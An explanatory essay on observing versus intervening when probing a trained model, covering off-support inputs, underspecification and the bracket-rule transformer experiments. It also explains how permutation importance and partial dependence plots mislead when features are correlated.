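# Sampling from the data or setting the inputs: two ways to probe a learned model

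## What is the difference between observing an input and setting it?

A trained machine-learning model is a program that turns an input (a loan application, a photograph, a passage of text) into an output, such as a credit decision, a label or the next word. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit a collection of examples, and the numbers then stay fixed. People who built the model or are affected by its decisions want to know how it behaves and which parts of the input matter to its output. People can rarely interpret the numbers inside a large model, so investigators often study its inputs and outputs instead. They can collect inputs that occur in practice and record the model's outputs, or they can make up inputs and record the outputs those produce.

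In statistics, this is the difference between an observational study and an experiment. The difference is easy to overlook with a model, because running the program looks the same in both cases. But the two procedures can give quite different numbers for what sounds like the same question, even when the model has only two yes-or-no inputs.

### The model and the data

The model function, written f, is the fixed map from inputs to outputs that a trained model computes. An input usually has several components, called features. With two features, f(x₁, x₂) is the output when the first feature is x₁ and the second is x₂. If the output is partly random, as when a language model samples its next word, f can be the average output or the probability of a particular output.

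An investigator can evaluate f at any input in the right format. A credit model that expects an age and an income will return a score for a nine-year-old with a salary of a million pounds. The function f does not flag this applicant as unusual, because it contains no record of how often any input occurs.

That information belongs to the data distribution, the probability distribution the inputs come from. The training examples, the held-out test examples and the cases that arrive after deployment may all follow different distributions, so a claim about "the data" is unclear unless the distribution is specified. The definitions below work for any of the three. The worked example uses the deployment distribution.

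The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability or, for continuous quantities such as income, positive density. (Mathematicians usually include the boundary points of this set too, which makes no difference here.) An input outside the support is called off-support. A very unusual input with a tiny but positive density is still inside the support, and is better called a low-density input. The function f is often defined on a far larger set of inputs than the support of any distribution from which the model's inputs have been drawn.

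### Seeing and doing

Conditioning on a feature means looking only at the cases where it happens to have a given value, without intervening to set that value. *From Dependence to Causation* (Lopez-Paz, 2016) describes this as filtering. One draws samples from the joint distribution, keeps those that match the chosen value, and averages the quantity of interest over them.

An intervention sets a variable to a value regardless of what would normally determine it. The usual notation, do(X = x), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X turned out to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after X is set to x.

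Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with an example of Pearl's about a farmer, a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. The season influences both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and sprinkler and rain together make the pavement slippery. Suppose the farmer looks up the days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes. Those days will cluster in certain seasons, so the rain on them is not typical of the year, and the slipperiness reflects that rain as well as the sprinkler. If the farmer goes out and sets the sprinkler to ten minutes on every day of the year, the season no longer has any bearing on it. With t for season, d for sprinkler time, r for rain and s for slipperiness, the distribution after the intervention is

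p(t, r, s | do(d)) = p(t) · p(r | t) · p(s | d, r).

Conditioning on d gives the same product, except that p(t | d) replaces p(t). The factor changes because observing d, unlike setting it, is evidence about the season.

Observing an input and setting it to the same value can imply very different outputs. Lopez-Paz gives a small system in which z is a random number with mean zero, x equals 5z, and y equals x + 5z. If one observes x = 1, then 5z must also be 1, so y is 2. If one sets x = 1, z still varies as before, so 5z averages zero and y averages 1. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which X and Y are both exact copies of a hidden common cause U that equals 1 with probability p. Observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, but setting X = 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at p because X has no effect on Y.

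Interventions are hard to carry out outside a computer. In a drug trial, researchers let chance decide who receives the drug, and *Causal Models*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the effect of this step as removing all the variables that would normally cause a person to take it. When an experiment is impossible, researchers have to infer from observations what an intervention would have done, and Lopez-Paz stresses that this requires assumptions about what causes what. Researchers studying a trained model avoid most of this trouble, because anyone who can run the model can set its inputs.

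### A model with two features

Suppose a lender's model takes two inputs: whether an applicant has a job (x₁ = 1 if so, 0 if not) and whether the applicant owns a car (x₂ = 1 or 0). The model approves everyone with a job and nobody else. That makes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where 1 means approval, so the car makes no difference to the output. Among the lender's applicants, however, those with jobs are more likely to own cars.

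| Job, x₁ | Car, x₂ | Probability | Applicants in 1,000 | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 450 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 450 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 50 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 50 | 0 |

To see how car ownership affects the model's output, an analyst might condition on x₂ = 1 by selecting the 500 applicants with cars. Of these, 450 have jobs and get approval, so the mean output is 450/500 = 0.9. Among the 500 without cars, the mean is 50/500 = 0.1. The difference of 0.8 makes it look as though owning a car greatly increases the chance of approval.

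A second analyst intervenes by overwriting the car field with 1 in all 1,000 files, leaving the job field alone, and running the model again. Five hundred of the applicants have jobs, so the mean output is 0.5. The mean output is also 0.5 when she overwrites the car field with 0, so the difference is zero.

Both analysts calculated correctly. If a bank clerk knows only that an applicant owns a car and wants to guess the model's decision, the right figure is 0.9, not 0.5. But 0.9 does not measure how the car field itself affects the decision, because car owners are more likely to have a job, and all of the 0.8 comes from the job.

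The example adapts one from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) by weakening the dependence between the two features. In the original, the features always agree, and the pairs (1, 1) and (0, 0) each have probability one half. Conditioning on x₂ = 1 then gives a mean output of 1, and conditioning on x₂ = 0 gives 0, as if the output depended on x₂. Setting x₂ to either value gives a mean output of 0.5.

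A record of cars and decisions, without the jobs, would not show which model the lender uses. Suppose a rival model does not use the job field and randomly approves 90% of car owners and 10% of everyone else. Its mean output is 0.9 among car owners and 0.1 among the rest, so the record looks the same as before. Overwriting the car field distinguishes the two models, because the rival's mean output becomes 0.9 and the original's becomes 0.5. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point about research on the internals of language models, where researchers often treat a correlation between an internal quantity and a behaviour as evidence that the quantity controls the behaviour. They ask researchers to name their estimand, the precise quantity that would answer the question, before choosing a method. The two analysts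 above had different estimands and could have avoided their argument by stating them.

### The two averages as formulas

In general an investigator fixes some of the features and leaves the others free. Write s for the values of the fixed features and r for the values of the free ones, with capital letters S and R for the same features as random quantities under the data distribution. The conditional average is

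E[f(s, R) | S = s] = Σ f(s, r) · P(R = r | S = s),

where the sum runs over all values r of the free features. The interventional average is

E[f(s, R)] = Σ f(s, r) · P(R = r).

Some authors, including Janzing and colleagues, call the second quantity the marginal expectation. For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. Both lines average values of the same function f, but with different weights, and one line may give zero weight to an input that the other includes. In the lender's case, with the car field at 1, the conditional average is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, because nine in ten car owners have a job. The interventional average is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, because half of all applicants have a job.

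The two averages are equal if the fixed and free features are statistically independent, because P(R = r | S = s) then equals P(R = r). They are also equal if f does not depend on the free features. For example, when the job field is fixed at 1, the mean output is 1 with both methods. The averages can differ only when the fixed and free features are dependent in the data and the model uses the free ones, which is usually the case in practice.

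An intervention breaks the dependence between the fixed features and the free ones, but not the dependences among the free features, as Janzing and colleagues state explicitly. This is easy to miss with only two features, because fixing one leaves only one free. Suppose three yes-or-no features always agree, each equal to 1 half the time, and let f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₂ · x₃, so that the output is 1 only when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. When x₁ is 1, the conditional average is 1, because the other two features must also be 1. Setting x₁ to 1 gives an interventional average of 0.5, because the pair (x₂, x₃) still comes from its own joint distribution, in which it is (1, 1) half the time and (0, 0) the other half. Shuffling x₂ and x₃ separately would give 0.25, which is the average for a population in which all three features are independent.

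The data distribution still matters when an investigator sets only some of the inputs, because the other inputs are drawn from it. If the share of the lender's applicants who have jobs differs between two cities, the interventional average can differ too, even with the same model and the same field overwritten with the same value.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the second formula describes an intervention, even though nobody has said what causes what. In the sprinkler example, the farmer needed to know that the season influences the rain. Here, they distinguish the true feature of a person or object from the number that someone enters into the program. The number is ordinarily a copy of the true feature, and an intervention on the model changes only the copy. Overwriting the car field doesn't give anyone a car, so it can't change anyone's job. The remaining fields therefore keep their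 natural joint distribution, and the only causal fact the calculation requires is that the program's inputs determine its output. The resulting "effect" is an effect on the program, and whether it has any bearing on the world outside is a separate question.

An analyst can sometimes compute the interventional average without running the model again. If she has the full records, including jobs, she can take the mean output in each row of the table and reweight the rows. The mean is 1 among car owners with a job and 0 among car owners without one. Half of all applicants have a job, so the result is 0.5, the same as if she had overwritten the field. This works only because every row she needs contains some applicants. In the version of Janzing and colleagues, the features always agree, so no applicant has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Collecting more observations would not fill that row, so she has to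 run the model on that input.

An input can affect a model's decisions even when the interventional average is flat. Suppose the lender has another model, which approves an applicant when exactly one of the two fields is 1. With the car field set to 1, it approves the half of the applicants without jobs; with the car field set to 0, it approves the other half. The interventional average is 0.5 both times, although changing the car field reverses the decision for every applicant. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) give a stricter test in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, a paper on explainable AI (XAI). They define an input as having no influence on an output only if changing that input never changes the output, for every setting of the other inputs. The lender's first model passes this test for the car field, and the new one fails it. Tull and colleagues add that a trained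 deep network will typically have no input that passes exactly, so in practice researchers measure how strong an influence is, which again requires choosing an average.

### When every input is fixed

The averages differed only because of the free features. If an investigator fixes all the features, there is nothing left to average over, so conditioning and intervening give the same output.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, states this special case, which he takes from Pearl, in a discussion of a parole board whose model predicts from a prisoner's recorded features whether the person will be reconvicted within five years. Write X for the complete list of features and Ŷ for the prediction. Then

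P(Ŷ = y | do(X = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | X = x).

The equation does not hold in general when only some of the inputs are specified. Conditioning on one feature, such as a postcode, provides information about every other feature associated with it, such as income, and the model may use those features too. Setting the postcode provides no information about them. When all the inputs are specified, there are no others left to infer, so the equation holds.

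Tschantz contrasts this with an intervention on the prediction itself. Among prisoners for whom the model predicts no reconviction, the share who are in fact not reconvicted is a measure of the model's accuracy, and the board can calculate it from its records. Setting the prediction to "no reconviction" for everybody replaces the model with a constant and releases everyone. The results would depend on facts about criminals and prisons, and to learn them the board would need either a risky experiment or a good causal theory of crime. It needs neither to find out what the model predicts for a given x, because it can simply run the model.

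A single evaluation f(x) therefore gives the same result whether x was observed or set. The lender's model approves an applicant with a job and no car, whether that applicant is one of the 50 in the files or one the analyst made up. The distinction between observing and setting matters when someone chooses which inputs to run, or how to weight them in an average, and then draws a conclusion from the result.

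The equation also has a condition attached: its right-hand side must exist. For yes-or-no features, a conditional probability is a fraction with the probability of the observed values underneath. All four rows of the lender's table have positive probability, so there the fraction is always defined. With features that always agree, the combination of a job and no car has probability zero, the fraction is zero over zero, and "the output among applicants with a job and no car" refers to nobody. The left-hand side has no such difficulty. One types in a 1 and a 0, and f(1, 0) = 1. (With continuous features every exact value has probability zero, and the condition becomes one of positive density.)

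### A freely chosen input

Tull and colleagues conclude in a footnote that feeding an input x to a model counts as conditioning on x, or as sampling from the data distribution, only if x lies in the distribution's support. Setting all the features, do(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ), can produce any x. A freely chosen input therefore counts as an intervention, and they say the same of common techniques in which researchers construct new inputs from old ones or push a model beyond its data.

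They add that this kind of intervention requires no specific causal knowledge. Some causal process lies behind the data distribution, perhaps one in which having a job leads to owning a car, but an investigator who sets every field overrides that process and doesn't need to know how it worked. The investigator needs only a program that accepts inputs and returns outputs. They also think that treating the model as a causal system adds nothing formally new. Causal theory is useful for predicting the results of interventions that nobody can carry out, but here anyone can carry out the interventions and inspect every variable.

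The causal vocabulary makes no difference to f(x) inside the support, and outside the support it only names what the investigator was already doing. The best reason to use it is that calling an input an intervention is a reminder that the investigator, not the data, supplied it. This matters because the usual evidence that a model works is its accuracy on a test set, which is an average over a data distribution. Off-support inputs don't contribute to that average, so a model could return anything for them without changing its test score. If someone runs the lender's model on a combination of fields that no applicant has ever had, the output is a true fact about f, but the accuracy figure gives no reason to trust it as a judgement about such an applicant.

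## Why can an intervention reach inputs the data never contain, and what decides the output there?

Dependence between features keeps some combinations out of the data. An intervention on one feature ignores that dependence, so it can produce those combinations. Suppose a model has two features, each equally likely to take any whole value from 1 to 10, and the two always match. Only ten of the 100 possible pairs then occur in the data. If an investigator sets the first feature to 3 and draws the second from its own distribution, the draw is a 3 only one time in ten. The other nine times, the result is a pair such as (3, 8), which has probability zero. The same is true for every other value of the first feature, so 90% of the evaluations behind the interventional averages are at inputs outside the support of the data. The conditional average uses only matching pairs, because a first feature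 of 3 always comes with a second feature of 3.

If three features with 10 values each always match, the data occupy 10 of the 1,000 possible cells, and independent draws land outside those 10 cells 99% of the time. When an interventional average fixes only one feature, its inputs land outside them 90% of the time, because the two free features still match each other.

Independent draws always cover every combination in the data. If a pair (x₁, x₂) has positive probability, then so do x₁ and x₂ separately, which makes P(x₁) · P(x₂) positive. Independent draws also produce combinations the data never contain when two values each occur but never occur together. Features can be dependent without leaving such gaps. Jobs and cars were strongly associated among the lender's applicants, but all four combinations occurred. Drawing the two fields independently therefore changes only how often each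 combination appears. Applicants with a job or a car but not both make up 10% of the files and 50% of the independent draws.

All these draws reuse values that each feature has taken in the data. An investigator who sets the inputs by hand can choose values that a feature has never taken there, and such values sometimes occur in real use too. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a controller that sets the voltages in a robot arm from camera images and receives an image with a pixel brighter than any in its training set.

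### What the training loss leaves open

Training chooses f by making a loss small. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is the penalty for the output f(x) when the right answer is y, and its average over the training distribution is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = Σ P(X = x) · E[ℓ(f(x), Y) | X = x],

where the sum runs over the inputs in the support. Off-support inputs contribute nothing to this average, just as they contribute nothing to test accuracy. If two functions f and g agree on the support, every term is the same for both, so R(f) = R(g) however much they differ elsewhere. Collecting more examples from the same distribution gives a better estimate of R, which doesn't help, because R itself is tied. In the ten-by-ten table, a yes-or-no function that is correct on the diagonal can take any values in the other 90 cells, so 2⁹⁰ functions (more than 10²⁷) have exactly the same expected loss.

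Many functions can fit the data equally well, but training returns only one of them. Take a linear model, f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose the two features are equal in every training example and the right answer is their common value. When both features equal t, the output is (w₁ + w₂)t, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Because the features are always equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its starting value.

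| Starting weights | Weights after training | Output at (4, 4) | Output at (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | 9 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | (2, −1) | 4 | 17 |

All four models fit the data perfectly, but at (9, 1) their outputs range from 1 to 17, although no right answer in training exceeded 10. The data influence the output at (9, 1) by fixing the sum of the weights, but they don't determine how that sum is divided. Here the initial weights determined the division, but other parts of the procedure can too. A penalty on large weights would favour an equal split. An optimiser that started with both weights at 0 and fitted one completely before changing the other would put the whole sum on the first. An architecture without a second input could only return x₁.

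This holds even in networks with layer norm, an operation that rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread. Layer norm can keep outputs bounded far from the data, but Ziomek and colleagues prove that some networks with layer norm achieve the lowest possible training loss and still have arbitrarily large outputs there. To prove that outputs stay bounded, they had to assume random initialisation and training by gradient descent.

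### Missing overlap

Statisticians who estimate causal effects from observational records face a similar gap. They usually require overlap, also called positivity, which means that people of every relevant kind have some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors never prescribe a drug to patients over 80, the records contain no treated patients of that age, and reweighting cannot produce an estimate of the drug's effect on them. The effect is then unidentified, meaning that different answers are equally compatible with the records. Researchers have to run a trial, rely on an assumption from pharmacology, or exclude patients over 80.

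A trained model can be run on an input missing from the data, so the effect on the program of changing (4, 4) to (9, 1) is always identified. The relationship in the world that the model was supposed to learn remains unidentified. An analyst who gets 17 at (9, 1) has measured the program correctly, but has learned mainly about its starting weights. In a drug study, a missing case appears as an empty row in a table, but a model's output doesn't show that the data lacked that input.

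*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways a model can fail in use. In the first, a misleading feature improves accuracy on the training distribution, as when surgeons' ink marks help a classifier to recognise skin cancer. Any model that fits such data well will have the same fault. In the second, the data can't distinguish the good solution from the bad ones. The paper attributes this second kind of failure to "a lack of positivity", a term from causal inference.

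### Models that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere

The same paper introduced the term underspecification for a training procedure that can return many models with equally good held-out performance. One example is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. Diseases with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow at 0.2 a day, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% for the first and 5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value of D.

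They found a similar pattern in large networks when they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the initial weights. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on about 51%, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same classes. None of these pictures is provably outside the support, so the experiment shows the effect of moving away from the bulk of the data to inputs where the training loss constrains the model only weakly.

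The competing solutions are hard to identify in photographs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with exactly two intended solutions. The researchers trained 270 small transformers, the network design behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. A model could count, accepting any string with as many opening as closing brackets, or it could check nesting, which also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when reading from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and all 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 conflict strings, which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one.

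On the conflict strings, 66 models always followed the counting rule. Another 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, only three of them perfectly, and many fell in between. Eighteen followed a rule nobody had planned, accepting a string if its first bracket was an opening one. They didn't use this rule on the training distribution, where it would have failed. Li and colleagues suspect that it survives from early in training and is suppressed on ordinary strings but active on the new ones.

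Which rule a model learned depended heavily on design decisions. No one-layer model learned nesting, while two-layer models tended towards it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting, so it is hard to argue that the penalty simply selects the simplest rule. The LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, leaned towards nesting in every run. Chance also mattered, since changing only the initial weights or only the order of the examples could shift accuracy on the conflict strings by more than 90 percentage points.

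### Predicting the rule from the inside

A model's internals might show which rule it has learned when test accuracy can't. Li and colleagues looked at attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine how much weight one position gives to each of the others. In some models, a head's weights at the end of a string separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. The researchers identified these heads using only ordinary strings, then predicted that any model with such a head would follow the nesting rule on the conflict strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the conflict strings. About a third of the models that favoured nesting had no such head.

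In one comparison, a simpler predictor, a statistical classifier given only a model's depth, width and weight decay, ranked a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the attention heads. But when the test models had a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the classifier's training data, its score fell to 54%, close to chance, while the heads scored 73%. The attention patterns therefore carry some information about the individual model beyond its depth, width and weight decay.

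Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict. They ablated the heads by forcing every one to spread its attention evenly. In models whose heads consistently picked out the violations on the conflict strings, ablation made the models follow the nesting rule less often, as expected. Other heads switched their preference depending on whether the string ended in violation. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more often after ablation, so the heads had been reducing the behaviour they predicted.

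This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the conflict strings. When they classified heads on ordinary strings, as they had for the predictions, ablation tended to reduce nesting behaviour for both types. In a second experiment, 79 language models turned English statements into questions, and an attention pattern again predicted which of two grammatical rules a model would apply, but ablating those heads changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues call the reversal an existence proof and don't claim that it is general. Ablation in the bracket models reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, even where it greatly changed the verdicts on conflict strings. Someone who tested ablation only on ordinary strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

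The same ambiguity affects the meaning of a single internal unit. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. A neuron that leads to masculine word forms could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no sentence in the training text distinguishes the two. Only the first reading would mean that the model infers gender from profession. To find out which is correct, an investigator has to write sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors.

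### Far from the data

Inputs can be extreme as well as new combinations of familiar parts, and at extreme inputs the architecture alone sometimes determines the output. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows this for networks that apply the function max(0, t) between layers. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region it is linear apart from a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the path αx can't leave a convex region and come back, so it eventually stays in one region. There, the score for class k is α · sₖ + aₖ, with sₖ and aₖ constant. The class with the largest slope sₖ therefore gains a growing lead in score, and because the network converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, its confidence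 in that class approaches 100%.

This happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. In the experiments, multiplying random noise by a median factor of 1.5 was enough to make a classifier of handwritten digits 99.9% confident. For three other datasets, the median factor was between 8 and 28. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. The result also depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance from stored points, become almost equally unsure about all classes far from the data, and random forests extrapolate in yet another way.

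*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a suitable form prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. Ziomek and colleagues show that a single layer norm keeps the output of infinitely wide networks bounded everywhere, on average over initialisations, whereas without one some training sets make the output grow without limit. They also trained small finite networks on a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Beyond the data, the networks without layer norm continued in a straight line, and those with it levelled off. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of the ReLU, grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other.

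In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions tended to drift towards a constant as inputs moved away from the training distribution, across eight image and text datasets. The constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each label in the training data. This finding challenged the idea that networks are typically overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers explain the drift by proposing that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller values in the later layers, so the network's fixed offsets dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause an error.

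The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of moving inputs away from the data. Hein and colleagues scaled inputs up without limit, while Kang and colleagues rotated images, added noise or replaced photographs with sketches. Both effects appear in Hein's results. The digit classifier had a mean confidence of 99% on digits and 46% on noise images, but 100% on noise that the researchers had adjusted to raise its confidence. An investigator who samples strange inputs can therefore form the opposite impression of a model from one who searches for strange inputs that make it confident.

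### Why the support is a poor guide to language and images

The argument about tied functions distinguishes sharply between inputs inside the support and inputs outside it. The two are easy to tell apart in a table with 100 cells, but for text the distinction depends entirely on which distribution is meant, and none of the obvious choices is very useful.

The first candidate for the support, the training set itself, is too narrow because it would make nearly every new text off-support, including many that models handle well. Suppose that only ten words would make sense at each point in a passage. There would then be 10²⁰ sensible passages of twenty words, and a corpus of ten trillion words can contain at most one in ten million of them. The held-out bracket strings of Li and colleagues were also new to the models, since the researchers had removed duplicates, and accuracy on them was still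 at least 99%.

Another candidate is the distribution that a language model defines. The model computes a score for every next token (a word or part of a word) and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. An exponential is never zero, so every token has positive probability at every step, and so does every string that fits in the model's context window. By this standard no string is off-support, not even a page of random characters. The distribution of everything people might write lies somewhere between these extremes, but nobody can list its support. The same problem arises with images. If a camera adds even a little Gaussian noise to each pixel, every possible picture has positive density, though for most pictures the density is extremely small.

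A weaker form of the identification argument applies to inputs that are possible but very unlikely. Such an input has little weight in the expected loss, so two functions can give different outputs for it and still have almost the same loss. A finite training set will also probably contain nothing like it. An investigator therefore needs a measure of how unlikely an input is.

### Density, typicality and distance

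The natural first choice is to fit a model of the data distribution and see how much density it assigns to the input. The estimate may be badly wrong for inputs unlike the data, which are the ones that matter here. In 2018, Hein and colleagues cited reports of generative models that gave high density to images from outside the class they were supposed to describe. For continuous inputs, density also depends on the scale used. Replacing income with its logarithm multiplies the density at each income by that income, which can change which of two applicants has the higher density.

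High density doesn't guarantee that an input is normal, either. If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is flipped 1,000 times, the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 10⁹⁵ times as probable as any particular sequence with 100 tails. But 1,000 heads is still very unlikely to occur, because the sequences with around 100 tails are so numerous that together they have almost all the probability. A language model may likewise assign a higher probability to a page that repeats one phrase than to an ordinary page.

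A typicality test corrects for this by checking whether an input is about as probable as inputs from the distribution usually are. For the coin, a long sequence normally has a surprise (minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability) of about 0.47 bits per flip. The run of heads has 0.15, so it fails the test. But a sequence of 900 heads followed by 100 tails has exactly the expected value and passes, even though such an orderly sequence would be extraordinary for a coin. The test reduces the input to one number, and an input can be strange in ways that don't change that number. Any errors in the estimated probabilities also carry over to the test.

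Measuring distance to the nearest training example requires a definition of distance but no density model. Swapping two neighbouring brackets can turn a properly nested string into a conflict string, while a new ordinary string can differ from every training string by more than that. Many researchers compare a network's internal features instead of raw inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that neither distance in feature space nor model uncertainty is the same as coming from a different distribution. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs doesn't need features that distinguish a fox from a dog, so a fox's features may closely resemble those of dogs. An ambiguous photograph of a real dog may leave the classifier uncertain. They conclude that larger models and more data don't remove the mismatch, and that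 density estimation also has fundamental limits.

Kang and colleagues used a fourth measure to order their datasets. They trained a small classifier to distinguish training inputs from evaluation inputs and recorded its average confidence in the correct label for the evaluation inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier couldn't tell the two apart, and 1 means it always could. This measure works for whole datasets but is less clear for a single input, and a more powerful classifier might separate two datasets by something as trivial as image compression.

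All these measures describe the input. A more direct way to test whether the data determined the output is to retrain the model several times and see whether the copies agree, as D'Amour and colleagues did. Disagreement is good evidence that the data did not determine the output, but agreement is weaker evidence that they did, because the copies share an architecture and a training procedure. All 60 of the one-layer bracket models trained with weight decay followed the counting rule, and anyone who had trained only those would have concluded that the data determined the rule. But the 30 two-layer models with the strongest weight decay, trained on the same kind of strings, all favoured nesting.

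## What goes wrong when one feature is changed and the rest are kept?

To explain a model trained on a table of data, analysts often change one column, leave the others as they are, and run the model again. The lender's second analyst did this when she overwrote the car field. Three standard tools automate this step. When features are dependent, all three run the model on inputs for which the training data may not have determined its output.

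### Three tools that change one column

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 to measure how much a model's accuracy relies on a feature. Take a table with N rows, where row i has features xᵢ and right answer yᵢ, and let L be the loss. The analyst shuffles column j, so that each row keeps its other features but receives the value of feature j from a random row. If x̃ᵢ is row i after the shuffle, the importance of feature j is

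VIⱼ = (1/N) Σ [L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))].

A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman proposed in the same year, shows how the average output changes with the feature. The analyst writes the same value x into column j of every row and averages the outputs, then repeats this for other values of x. With rᵢ for the remaining features of row i,

PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σ f(x, rᵢ).

This is the interventional average, estimated from the table. It may or may not also estimate a causal effect in the world. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots f(x, rᵢ) against x for a single row, without averaging, so a partial dependence plot is the average of the ICE curves. Averaging can hide differences between rows that the ICE curves show. For the lender's model that approved applicants with exactly one of the two fields equal to 1, the partial dependence on the car field is flat, but half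 of the ICE curves rise from 0 to 1 and the other half fall from 1 to 0.

All three tools combine a value of feature j with values of the other features that may never occur with it. *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose features include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The tools remain popular because they take little compute, have no settings to tune and work with any model.

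### A test with known answers

To find out whether such inputs distort the results, Hooker and Mentch simulated data for which they knew the right ranking. Ten features each ranged uniformly from 0 to 1, and the response was

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise.

Because the features share a scale, the coefficients give their order of importance: x₁₀ first, then x₉, then x₁ through x₅ tied, with the irrelevant x₆ last. The researchers generated 2,000 observations and trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a small neural network and a linear model. In one version of the data all the features were independent, and in the other x₁ and x₂ had a correlation parameter of 0.9.

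With independent features, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for all three models. With the correlation, it ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅ for the random forest and the neural network, although all five have the same coefficient. It also often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉, which has a larger coefficient. The ranking for the linear model did not change.

In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, which should have put them below x₃, x₄ and x₅ in importance. In small samples, even a weak correlation made them rank above those features. With larger samples, the error disappeared for weak correlations but not for strong ones, where the average rank of x₁ and x₂ (counting up from the least important feature) never fell below 5, although their coefficients imply a rank of 4.

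Errors like these can worsen a model whose features are chosen using the ranking. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, describe an analyst who repeatedly discards the feature ranked least important and retrains the model. This could keep correlated features that are largely redundant and discard features that predict better.

### Why the linear model was not misled

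Suppose f is linear with coefficient βⱼ on feature j. Shuffling column j changes the prediction for row i by βⱼ times the difference between the new value and the old one. Under squared loss, the importance is the average square of that change. (The model's original errors add nothing on average, because least-squares fitting leaves them uncorrelated with every feature.) The average squared difference between two random draws from a column is twice its variance, so

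VIⱼ = 2βⱼ² · Var(xⱼ).

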